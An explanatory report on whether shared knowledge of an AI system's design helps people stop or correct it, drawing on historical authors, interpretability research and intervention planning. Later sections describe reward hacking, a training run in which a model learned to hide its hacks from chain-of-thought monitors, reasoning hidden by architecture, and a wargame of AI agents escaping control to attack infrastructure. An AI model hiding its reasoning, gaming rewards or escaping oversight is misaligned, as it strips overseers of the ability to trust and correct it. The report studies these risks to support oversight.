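# Shared understanding of an AI system's design and the ability to stop it

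## The argument and its origins

If only a few people understand how a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system works, too few may be able to step in when it becomes dangerous. Sharing that understanding with more people, in more than one organisation, would therefore make it more likely that somebody can stop or fix the system.

The parts of this argument come from authors who wrote between 1960 and 2025, with different machines in mind and often with different worries. Put together, they give five premises:

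1. People may have to stop or correct a powerful AI system while it is running.
2. Stopping or correcting it takes people who understand its design.
3. Few people understand its design.
4. People so few in number may fail to act.
5. Sharing the understanding more widely would help more than it harms.

In this report, stopping a system means ending its operation in all its copies. Correcting it means changing it so that it no longer does the harmful thing but stays in use. Intervention covers both, as well as acts that only limit what the system can do. Understanding a design means having design knowledge, which is knowledge of how people built the system, how it works inside, where it runs and how its operators run it. Knowledge concentration means that few people or few organisations hold that knowledge. The proposed remedy is shared understanding, which means that many people, in more than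 one organisation, hold design knowledge and can use it.

Premise 1 is the easiest to accept. It requires a real chance that a system will do serious harm after people have deployed it, and that the harm will unfold slowly enough for people to intervene. The system does not have to be smarter than people or have goals. If a system did all its damage in one second, no one could intervene, and the rest of the argument would not apply.

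Premise 2 holds only if not understanding a system's design can prevent people from stopping it. People without that understanding can still unplug a system if it has a single plug and they know where the plug is and when to pull it. The premise therefore requires important cases where this is not enough, because the system runs in many places, people depend on it and need it repaired rather than shut down, or the harm is invisible to people who do not know what to look for.

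Whether premise 3 is true depends on how many people understand the system, and that number depends on what "understand" means. The word must mean the same thing here as in premise 2. If it means being able to explain why the system produced a particular output, premise 3 is easily true, since perhaps nobody can do this, but premise 5 fails because there is nothing to share. If it means knowing the shutdown procedure, a great many people may qualify, and anyone else could learn it in an afternoon. For the argument to work, "understand" must refer to knowledge that is hard enough to be scarce but easy enough to pass on.

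Premise 4 requires a reason why the few would fail (they are away, mistaken, overruled, or have a financial interest in not noticing) and a reason why a larger group would fail less. Newcomers who share the same employer and blind spots add little.

Premise 5 is a comparison, and the practical recommendation depends on it. A person can accept the first four premises and still reject this one, because thieves and saboteurs can also study a design that is open to rescuers. The premise also requires that sharing information about a system leads people to understand it, which disclosure alone does not guarantee.

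### Neural networks, training and weights

Most leading AI systems today are built around a neural network, a program made of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a stored number called a weight, adds up the results and passes a new number on. The weights set how strongly one unit affects the next, and so they determine how the network responds to what a user types.

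The weights are set by training, not written by hand. The network produces an answer to an example, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, then repeats this with more examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the research by an international group of experts, the first stage of training takes a model through billions or trillions of examples, lasts weeks or months, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In a second stage, developers refine the model, for instance by rewarding the outputs they want. They then combine it with other software, such as a chat window, filters that block harmful requests, and web browsing tools, to form the AI system.

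A programmer who wants an ordinary program to behave differently can look for the line responsible and edit it. A trained network has no such line, and inspecting its weights does not show what they do. The weights are stored in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computers can run as many copies of the model as the computers can handle. An open-weight model is one whose developer lets anyone download, run and change the weights.

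### Wiener and Weizenbaum

The first two premises go back to Norbert Wiener, the mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. His *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) argues against the assumption that because people make machines, they can interfere with them whenever they like.

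Wiener's main example was a program that played checkers. The simplest kind of game-playing machine gave fixed numerical weights to such things as pieces won and lost, and chose the move with the best total. A learning machine also reviewed past games and changed its weights to match the games that ended in a win. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the checkers program could beat its programmer. Wiener concluded that with such techniques, the designer and operator lose "an effective understanding" of many of the steps by which the machine reaches its conclusions. Training a neural network also adjusts numerical weights in light of results, but there are vastly more of them.

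The next step in Wiener's argument matters most for premise 2. He argued that being able to change the machine's course is not enough, because people may lack the information they need to decide when to act. He compared this with locomotor ataxia, a condition in which the patient's muscles and motor nerves may be sound, but the patient cannot sense the body's position and so cannot stand up. Someone who has a working off switch but doesn't know when to press it has much the same problem. Wiener allowed that people might always be able to understand a machine's behaviour eventually, but said this might happen long after the machine has finished its task, too late to prevent anything.

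Wiener illustrated the point with the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, in which a boy makes a broom carry water while his master is away and is close to drowning when the master returns. Wiener remarked that if the boy had needed to look for the stopping spell in his master's books, he might have drowned before he found it. The house contains a working spell, but the boy doesn't have time to learn it. The story is also a case of knowledge concentration, since only the absent master knows the spell, but Wiener did not discuss this. He added a slower example, in which a bottle factory runs on a program for maximum output and its owner goes bankrupt, surrounded by unsaleable bottles, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

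Wiener therefore defended premises 1 and 2 and did not address the other three. He saw speed as the obstacle. He did not consider how many people understood a machine, and having more of them would help with his problem only if some of them understood it sooner. He also did not propose spreading the knowledge. He advised that when people cannot interfere efficiently with a machine once it has started, they should make quite sure beforehand that the purpose put into it is the one they really want.

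Arthur Samuel, who wrote IBM's checkers program, replied in the same journal, *Science*, four months later. In the passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*, he insisted that a machine has no will. Any intentions it seems to show are the programmer's, or follow from them by the programmer's rules. If that were the whole truth, at least one person would always know what a machine was doing. But Wiener's argument does not need machines to have a will (the bottle factory has none), and Samuel's description fits trained networks badly, because their developers specify the training procedure and the networks learn their patterns from the data.

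Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist also at MIT, found a similar problem in programs that did not learn. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972), he distinguished two kinds of software. Some programs rested on a stated theory, so a user who doubted an answer from Mathlab, a program for applied mathematics, could check it against the mathematics. But many of the programs that governments and armed forces relied on were huge patchworks of techniques that programmers had strung together until they worked. He had in mind the Pentagon's war games and the systems that selected targets in Vietnam.

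Teams of programmers built these systems over many years. By the time a system came into use, most of the original programmers had left or turned to other things, and no single person or small team could understand its inner workings. Weizenbaum concluded that decisions would follow rules that nobody knew explicitly, and that the system of rules would become "immune to change", because any substantial alteration to something nobody understands in detail is very likely to break it. His example was the operating systems of certain large computers. Nobody liked them or could change them much, and nobody could get rid of them because too many people had come to depend on them.

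Weizenbaum quoted Wiener as having foreseen all this, but the two describe different causes. In Wiener's account the makers can't keep up with the machine, while in Weizenbaum's they leave it. Weizenbaum's version fits premise 3 better, and in one way it goes further, since he was describing systems that nobody understood rather than systems that few did. It also supports premise 2, but only for correcting a system. People can't stop the systems he describes because they depend on them, and shared understanding would not by itself change that. For example, people would keep a payroll computer running on payday even if many more of them knew exactly how to switch it off.

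In support of premise 1, he reported that a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once on 11 September 1971, and he warned that a similar error in a military system could launch nuclear missiles. He supported the claim about understanding with examples but no measurements, so it rests on his testimony as an experienced insider. As a remedy, he called for modesty. He said computer scientists should make the limits of their systems plain and refuse some kinds of work, but he did not ask anyone to publish a design.

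### Hibbard and the petition

That demand came from Bill Hibbard of the University of Wisconsin–Madison. He had written open-source software, whose code anyone may read and change, since the 1980s. His paper *Open Source AI* (2008) appeared in the proceedings of the first conference on artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with abilities as broad as a human's, held in Memphis in March of that year.

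Hibbard's central argument is political. Modern societies run on specialists, who often act as agents for other people: legislators for citizens, executives for shareholders. An agent can become corrupt and serve himself at the expense of the people he represents, so an essential safeguard is transparency, which lets those people see what he is doing. Building an AI more capable than humans will take expertise and resources that only a few people have, and the results will affect everybody. So the designers and the managers who pay for the work represent all of humanity, Hibbard wrote, "whether they like it or not". Law and public opinion do not yet treat them that way. Once they do, the designers and managers will be subject to the same requirement of transparency, which for AI includes an open-source design. Hibbard thought a small group might also use AI to rule everyone else, a danger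 missing from the usual picture of AI against humanity.

A separate argument for open publication is that it helps people find mistakes. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had proposed designing an AI that could be mathematically proven friendly to humans. Hibbard doubted that this was possible, because an AI's intentions have to take effect in the physical world, and if nobody can prove what it will achieve there, nobody can prove that it will keep to them. Without a guarantee, the next best thing is for as many intelligent people as possible to search the design for flaws. Even if a proof were possible, proposed proofs often contain errors, and open publication is the best way to find them.

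Hibbard also expected openness to set a cooperative tone in politics, citing his experience with Vis5D, a 3D data display program he had made open source in 1989. None of his fears about releasing it had come true. He called this evidence anecdotal, and it is weak even as an anecdote, because a display program is of little use to a malicious user. He acknowledged that open designs could help malicious builders, but believed that well-meaning builders could outcompete them.

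In his paper, Hibbard defends premise 5. He also supports premise 4, giving corruption as the reason a few people might fail, and largely assumes premise 3. Premises 1 and 2 hardly appear. He wanted many people to read a design and find its errors, and he wanted the public to be able to watch the designers. Neither requires anyone to shut down a running machine in an emergency. He did not argue that people who have studied a design for flaws would also be useful in a crisis, though that is a reasonable guess.

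Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who co-founded the open-source project OpenCog, supported the same cause more hesitantly. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, appealed to a saying among open-source programmers, "Given enough eyeballs, all bugs are shallow", and reported that a closed project rarely gets the same quality of criticism as a public one. They also listed ways a small trusted group can go wrong: someone subverts its leaders, an outsider takes it over by force, or a member defects for money or power. This list gives some support to premise 4. They were tentative about premise 5. They thought openness "probably preferable", but saw no rigorous way to weigh it against the danger that terrorists would use a public project to build something destructive.

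The 2016 petition put the case to the public. In the article behind it, *Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, Goertzel, Hibbard and colleagues (2016) asked for transparency about what AI is used for and how it works. Their first reason applied Hibbard's point about errors to a specific danger. Experimental AI systems had already reached their goals in ways that broke their designers' unstated assumptions, and the world's computer scientists could search for such weaknesses and propose fixes, as programmers do for Linux. They also argued that developers who feel they are falling behind in a race may expose the public to risk, and that a public that knew of the risk could act to prevent it. They expected other benefits, such as exposing hidden political persuasion and helping poorer countries adapt the technology.

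The petition, *Transparent AI*, by Hibbard, Baladis and colleagues, went online with the help of iCog Labs, an Ethiopian software firm. Signers agreed only that developers should build and deploy advanced AI in a transparent and open way, a weaker demand than the article's. On the organisers' mailing list, Victoria Krakovna replied to Hibbard's post *Getting the word out about the petition* (2016), objecting that this combined two separate demands, since developers can tell people what an AI is for and how it works without releasing its code. In another message that March, Hibbard said the aim was to build support for transparency so that an informed public could decide what restrictions to put on the technology.

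The petition thus defends premise 5 and the part of premise 4 that concerns rivalry and self-interest. It comes closer to premise 1 than Hibbard's paper did, because it mentions systems that misbehave and a public that acts. Stopping itself comes up only in Hibbard's *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), where governments detect and stop secret AI projects. They can do so because of public opinion, large and visible computing resources, and AI that is good at finding other AI, not because they know the particular system's design.

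### The argument restated for current systems

The closest recent statement is *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Kokotajlo predicted that the first company to build AGI would keep it secret for months. Only a few dozen people would then be responsible for finding out whether the system is trustworthy, and a similarly small group of executives and officials would read their reports and decide which worries to dismiss. He thought that group would most likely end up with an untrustworthy system that they believed was trustworthy.

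Kokotajlo's argument covers premises 3 and 4 directly, but its reason for failure differs from Hibbard's. The few can be honest and still be wrong, because they are in a hurry and would prefer to think they have taken no great risk. For premise 5, Kokotajlo proposed a middle course in which many outside scientists study the latest models and criticise the company's case for their safety, while the weights stay locked up. He had earlier thought openness harmful because it would speed up a race between developers, but changed his mind when he concluded that the race was happening anyway. His figure of a few dozen people is a forecast, and he said he was not confident in the argument as a whole.

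Some of what he feared is already visible. The public and policymakers know little about how developers build and safeguard most advanced models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and they know least about models that companies use internally but have not released. The number of informed people inside the companies may also be shrinking, because employees do not learn how a system behaves from work that AI does for them. Developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of their safety and oversight work, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

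## What it means to understand an AI system

Knowledge of an AI system's design comes in at least six kinds: how the system behaves, where its copies run, how its operators run it, what code and architecture it uses, how its developers trained it, and what it computes internally. Some kinds are much scarcer or harder to pass on than others, and someone can know a lot about one and almost nothing about the rest.

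### Six kinds of design knowledge

Suppose a company uses an AI agent, a model that can run programs and change files without a person approving each step, to maintain its customers' databases. One night the agent starts deleting backups.

People who know how an AI system normally behaves are the most likely to notice when it behaves unusually. Anyone who can use the system, including customers and outside testers, can learn some of this. An engineer who has watched an agent for months may know that it deletes files whenever a disk is nearly full, and can then predict the next deletion and prevent it by adding storage. The prediction may fail if conditions differ from those the engineer has seen.

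Understanding a system's deployment means knowing where its copies run and what each copy has permission to do, including which disks it can write to, which passwords it holds, and whether it can spend money. The company that operates the system should know this. A person with this information can work out what the system could damage and cut off its access, even if they know nothing about neural networks. Nobody has a full list of the copies of an open-weight model, because anyone can start one without telling anyone.

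The operating procedures state which command stops the agent, who may give it, what else will stop working, and how to restore an earlier version. They let even a new employee act within minutes, though only in ways that somebody planned for.

This much understanding is probably enough for the company to manage the problem until morning. It may need to understand more to find out why the agent deletes backups and to correct that behavior while customers keep using the agent.

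The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers and units, and the code is the software that runs the network and connects it to files, filters and tools. The developer's engineers know both. Outsiders can know the architecture of an open-weight model, because they need it to run the weights. An engineer who knows the code might find that an agent can delete backups only because a colleague switched on a setting for a test, and could then switch it off.

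If the code is in order, the next thing to check is the training recipe, which consists of the data, the behaviour that the developers rewarded, and the order of the stages. Someone who knows the recipe might remember that the developers rewarded the agent for finishing jobs within a storage limit and never thought of penalising it for deleting backups. That would be an educated guess about the cause, but it would suggest how to retrain the agent and what else it might delete. Outsiders usually get only a summary of the recipe. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which accompanied one of the company's leading models, devotes about one of its more than 90 pages to how Google trained the model and more than thirty to the risk of misuse.

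The remaining kind of understanding is of the internal computations, meaning how the network turns its input into an output. Understanding these could help someone tell whether the agent mistakes backups for duplicates or has learned that deleting backups improves its score. These faults look the same from outside but need different fixes. Studying the computations directly requires the model's weights, so only the developer and people it gives access to can do this for a closed model. Few people have the necessary skills, and until recently it was doubtful whether anyone could do it well.

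### Access, disclosure and verification

A person who downloads an open-weight model has access to every number in it but may understand nothing about it. Disclosure goes further because the developer explains something about the model, but that explanation may not be enough to understand it either.

In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argued that the main aim of programming is for programmers to build a theory of how the program solves the problem at hand, rather than to produce programs. By a theory he meant knowledge that lets a person explain why each part of the program is the way it is and respond sensibly when a customer wants a change.

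One of his cases was a large system whose maker employed programmers to install it and find its faults. Outside programmers had the documentation and full guidance from the maker's staff, but they still regularly ran into difficulties, usually because they had not properly understood the documentation. The maker's own programmers could easily resolve these difficulties. This is one man's account, with no measurements, but the outside programmers had about as much disclosure as anyone could ask for.

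Naur concluded that a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. In the passage that the blog post *Theory of a program* quotes, he added that a dead program may go on running and producing useful results. Its death becomes visible only when someone asks for a change and nobody can answer intelligently. To revive it, a new team has to rebuild the theory. The patchwork systems that Weizenbaum described were dead in this sense. (When an AI system writes the code, it is fair to ask whether any programmer builds the theory in the first place.)

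Naur's account, like Weizenbaum's, supports premise 2 for correcting a system but not for stopping one. It also makes premise 5 more demanding than it sounds. If Naur was right, a developer that wants outsiders to be able to repair its system has to let them work on it alongside people who already know it, because publishing documents will not be enough.

People who lack a theory of a system must either trust it or refuse to use it. In *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT thesis supervised by Weizenbaum, Rosenberg (1980) argued that the incomprehensibility of large computer systems is closely tied to the need to trust them. But this trust doesn't have to be blind, because people can verify a system (check that it meets a stated standard) without understanding it.

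A mathematical proof is an extreme example of this. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about the function that encodes the prime numbers. There was no paper, as Maier (2026) pointed out in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A person reading one line per second without stopping would need more than six months to read them.

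The Lean community certified the proof the next day and listed its checks in a blog post, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Experts in number theory had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Lean's library of mathematics, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted every step. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one of them took less than 28 minutes.

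Understanding the proof is taking longer. The mathematician Michael Rubinstein ran further checks, which all passed, and began writing a guide for human readers with the help of three AI systems (*Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). By 22 November the draft guide was 265 pages long and still relied on thirteen intermediate statements it did not prove. A shortened proof of about 76,000 lines, which a person could at least read in a reasonable time, followed on 25 November.

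So people can safely rely on something that none of them has read. This worked here because they knew exactly what the proof was supposed to establish, but nobody has an equally exact statement of what it means for an AI agent to do no harm. Where someone can write down a precise limit, such as a list of disks the agent may not touch, ordinary software can enforce it, which somewhat weakens premise 2. Verification is less useful for repairs, because a failed check can show which step is wrong but somebody still has to think of a better one.

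### The objection that a trained model has no design

In Naur's account, programmers build their theory of a program while they write it. The makers of a trained network don't write it directly, so they may have no such theory to share.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that when a model summarises a financial document, its developers have no precise idea why it chooses certain words over others. He repeated his co-founder Chris Olah's saying that such systems are "grown more than they are built". Anthropic's interpretability team wrote on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* in late 2025 that "nobody really knows how they work internally". The researchers Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath compare the study of AI models to biology, because the mechanisms emerge without anyone programming them.

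If nobody understood AI models in any sense, the argument would have two problems. Premise 2 would imply that nobody can stop or correct a model, yet developers withdraw and retrain models all the time. And premise 5 would be a recommendation to share an understanding that doesn't exist.

But the objection concerns only the internal computations. Amodei himself noted that developers set the architecture, the broad type of data and the training algorithm, much as a gardener chooses the species, the water, the light and the trellis. A gardener can't explain the exact shape of a vine but knows roughly where it will grow and can cut it back. People also decide how the system is deployed and operated, and they should have written those decisions down. Much of the design can therefore be shared, but the internal computations leave a large gap, and its size depends on how well researchers can now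 interpret them.

### What researchers can read inside a network

A network's units are called neurons, and a neuron's activation is the number it outputs for a given input. Early interpretability researchers looked for neurons that responded to one recognisable thing, and they found some in image models, such as a neuron that detected cars. In language models, however, most neurons were "an incoherent pastiche of many different words and concepts", according to Amodei. The usual explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons and mixes unrelated concepts in each one.

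To separate the concepts, researchers trained a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to find combinations of neurons that each stand for one concept. They call these combinations features. Anthropic used this method to find more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and 30 million is about 3 percent of a billion.

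Researchers could also use the features they found to change a model's behavior and trace its reasoning. When they amplified the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. They could also follow the features for "Dallas" and "Texas" to "Austin" when a model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*, a report on Anthropic's work, said such tracing took a few hours of human effort even for a prompt of only tens of words. Amodei set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027, and bet that a dependable "MRI for AI" would exist within five to ten years.

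In 2026 several groups returned to studying single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described as compactly with neurons as with sparse autoencoders. This matters because researchers who study neurons are examining the model itself rather than a second network trained to approximate it.

Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability company, made the strongest version of the claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). In 2023, researchers on a project Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7 percent of neurons by their most generous measure. The 2026 paper instead counts each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". Cammarata estimated that in Qwen3-32B, an open-weight language model, about 90 percent of these poles have one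 main job, about 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained.

Part of the difference comes from better tools and newer models, and part from a new interpretation of what had looked chaotic. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might think it mixed unrelated things. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the audits preliminary. The 90 percent figure also depends on what counts as one job.

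Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), is easier to test. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues studied another model in the Qwen family. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of activations in the parts they tested, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 percent. They then had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron does. Using only the description, a second AI model could distinguish a passage that makes the neuron fire from a random passage with 95 percent accuracy. This test is fairly easy because random text is usually about something else. In a harder test, they disabled a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones guessed from the description. This undid 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could undo. They acknowledge that some neurons mix unrelated meanings.

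Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, one of them in its fellowship programme, reached a similar view by a different method. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, they looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire, and tested their explanations by switching neurons off or moving their outputs to other layers. One neuron in an open-weight Llama model fires both for a question about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for one about the author of the fourth Gospel. Its output shows what the two questions have in common, because it adds the word "John" each time. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of them stood for concepts related to that fact.

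Their second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), comes closest to the question of intervention. It uses neurons to detect harmful text, steer a model's behaviour and help an auditor find hidden habits. It also examines models from which other researchers had tried to remove dangerous knowledge about hacking. Most of the methods tested seemed to hide the knowledge without removing it, so someone who judged those models by their answers would have thought the correction had worked. This is good evidence for premise 2, because a person needed to know about the internals to find out whether the correction had worked.

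The new results have critics. The blog post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep, word by word, to stay within the same 2.9 percent rise in error. The share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold, so an investigator has more to read in larger models. Another blog post, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), welcomed Goodfire's work but noted that nobody outside the leading companies can tell whether it applies to models whose architecture is secret.

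Descriptions of single neurons are also not enough to predict how a model will behave, much as a dictionary with an entry for nearly every word of a language is not enough to predict what a particular speaker will say next. And because AI agents write the descriptions, a complete set for a large model might end up public but unread, like the 17 million lines of Lean.

Even so, the objection is weaker than it was in 2025. Researchers can now write down what many parts of a network do and check whether they are right. The critics could test Goodfire's claims within weeks because the models were open-weight, which shows that this knowledge can spread beyond one organisation. But nobody has yet shown that they understand a whole leading model well enough to predict what it will do in a new situation.

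### Written reasoning

A much easier way to find out how a model reached an answer is to read the notes it wrote while working, which researchers call its chain of thought. *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) explains that a model can do only so much computation in one step, so to solve a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and uses that as input for the next step. Anyone with access to these notes can learn something from them without training in interpretability, which makes them the easiest evidence about a model's workings to share.

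A model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, can be very informative. In *CoT Monitoring* (2025), OpenAI researchers looked for reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward through a shortcut its developers did not intend. They had a second model read the chain of thought of o3-mini, one of the company's reasoning models, as o3-mini worked on programming tasks. This could catch far more reward hacking than watching o3-mini's actions and outputs alone, and it worked even when the second model was GPT-4o, which is weaker than o3-mini. A supervisor may therefore not need to be as capable as the system it supervises, as long as the system writes down what it is doing.

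A July 2026 paper in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found that Claude has a small set of internal representations that it can report on, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. Even a sincere chain of thought would therefore cover only part of what the model computes.

Training can also make the notes misleading. If developers reward a model for notes that contain nothing suspicious, it may learn to leave out the suspicious parts without changing its behaviour. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz argued that developers should never train on the evidence they use to catch misbehaviour, because this teaches the model to obscure its thinking.

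Google reported a case of this in October 2026, when it published its safety report and a post by two of its researchers, Dragan and Popa (2026), *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, a penalty for reward hacking had accidentally also been applied to the written reasoning. According to the report, as quoted in Cheng (2026), *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, words associated with hacking became 61 percent less frequent during training, while signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26 percent. The share of hacks that the model failed to mention rose from 11.2 percent to 36.4 percent.

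Someone reading only the notes would have thought the problem was going away when it was getting worse. In a comparable Google run where the penalty could no longer affect the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its hacks about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The evidence of a decline comes from one small run, and even at the end of it the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its hacks. The notes were still useful but less reliable, and a reader who did not know about the penalty would have had no reason to trust them less.

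A model's architecture also affects how much of its thinking appears in its notes. On 1 September 2026 The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that OpenAI had built its new Astra model with a technique that improved its performance but meant it would reveal less of its thinking. The technique, recurrent depth, passes information through the same layers several times, so the model can do more work before it has to write anything down. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, whom Hashim quotes, said that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

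OpenAI's chief scientist replied that the company was committed to keeping its models' chains of thought interpretable (Kahn, 2026, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*). In a 2025 paper, he and his co-authors had also asked developers to report how readable their models' reasoning remained (Constantin, 2026, *Astra appears to think without showing its work*). Outsiders need such reports because the text alone does not show how much thinking a model did without writing it down. To judge that, they need to know something about the model's architecture and training, which for a closed model they can learn only from the developer or from a leak.

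## What it takes to stop or correct an AI system

A company whose AI agent is deleting backups can stop the agent, correct it, or limit it, for example by removing its permission to delete files while it continues its other work. Restoring the deleted backups is a separate task, and it is impossible if nobody kept another copy of the data.

These options require very different amounts of knowledge. Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, uses the example of a car that parks itself. A driver who sees preschoolers coming can pause the car and let it continue once they have passed, without knowing anything about how it works. If the car is instead about to roll onto the unprotected soil around a tree, the driver could steer by hand for a while or make the car turn earlier this once. Herrmann argues that the driver should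 then know whether the sensors can't detect the soil, the software misinterprets the sensor data, or a camera is just dirty. People can only intervene if they can tell where an intervention is possible and what effect it will have. Herrmann supports this with examples rather than experiments.

### Noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting

To stop or correct an AI system, somebody has to notice that something is wrong, diagnose it, decide what to do, and act. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes nearly the same sequence in analyzing how safeguards against AI disasters could fail. Each step takes a different kind of design knowledge, as well as authority and access, which understanding can't replace.

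| Step | Design knowledge | Authority | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | How the system normally behaves | None, but someone must take the report seriously | Outputs, activity logs, written reasoning |
| Diagnosing | Code, training recipe, sometimes internal computations | Permission to inspect the system and its users' data | Logs, code, weights |
| Deciding | Where the system runs and what depends on it | The right to order an interruption and accept its cost | The people who made the diagnosis |
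| Acting | Operating procedures | Orders that other people will follow | Passwords, control panels or the machines themselves |

Few people have everything listed in the table. A customer may be the first to notice that the backups are missing but can't read the agent's code. An engineer who could find the cause may not be authorized to shut down a service that thousands of companies pay for, and the manager who is authorized may not know which command to use. Knowledge of the training recipe and the internal computations is the scarcest, and it matters mainly for diagnosis. Premise 2 is therefore strongest where people can't act sensibly without a diagnosis.

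The computer scientist Conitzer (2026) points out in *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* that an off switch is useful only if people can judge well when to use it and then use it. "Neither is a given", Conitzer writes, because people may have trouble assessing the system, or may understand the danger and still be tempted to keep enjoying the benefits.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four exercises in which the research organisation RAND had people work through such a crisis. The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former US government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior security advisers. In the game's scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. One week later in the game, the participants learned that AI agents outside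 anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

Until they knew the cause, the participants struggled to choose a response, because the best responses were incompatible. They wanted to mobilise against China if it was responsible, but wanted its help to lock down networks if an AI agent was. They found some measures worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised, but they didn't know which infrastructure to unplug. Many also noted that the people with the relevant AI skills mostly work for private companies. The exercises illustrate that people with enormous authority may lack the knowledge they need to use it, but can't show how likely such confusion is, because RAND wrote the scenario to make the cause unclear.

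### The timing condition

An intervention also has to be quick enough. If the clock starts when the harmful behaviour begins, the condition is:

time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act < time until the harm is irreversible

In this invented example, an AI agent will have deleted the last backup after 10 hours. The staff take 2 hours to notice, 6 to diagnose the fault, 3 to decide what to do and 1 to act, so they stop the agent after 12 hours, which is too late. If a colleague who knows the training recipe cuts the diagnosis to 2 hours, the total falls to 8 and at least one backup survives.

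The staff could also skip the diagnosis and shut everything down, which would take 6 hours. But somebody would have to order the shutdown without knowing the cause, and may well hesitate. If that decision took 7 hours instead of 3, even this shutdown would come too late.

Wiener warned that people may understand a machine only after it has finished its task. In that extreme case, diagnosis alone takes longer than the time available. Shared understanding could help people notice and diagnose a problem sooner. It does little to help them act sooner unless the additional people also have the passwords, and it could slow the decision if more people have to agree.

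The condition is a simplification, because the steps can overlap and harm usually becomes irreversible gradually, as the backups are deleted one by one. Limiting a system can also extend the deadline. If an operator revokes the agent's file-deletion permission in the third hour, the remaining backups are safe, and the engineers can spend a week on the diagnosis.

Automation can make several of the steps almost instant. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, recommends automatic circuit breakers for accidents, such as AI systems reacting to one another faster than people can follow. Automatic systems already halt stock trading when prices fall too fast and shut down nuclear reactors when a reading passes a safe limit. If the breaker fails, the system should disconnect.

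A circuit breaker still requires knowledge of the system's design, but its designers need that knowledge in advance. They have to choose which reading should trip the breaker and make sure tripping it is safe (at Chernobyl, pressing the shutdown button made things worse). Some laws require a stop function, but this only helps people carry out a stop.

For an AI system that actively works against people, Gruetzemacher instead recommends that officials authorise increasingly severe measures and keep each one in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. But people would first have to diagnose whether they were facing an accident or an adversary. No real incident has yet tested this framework.

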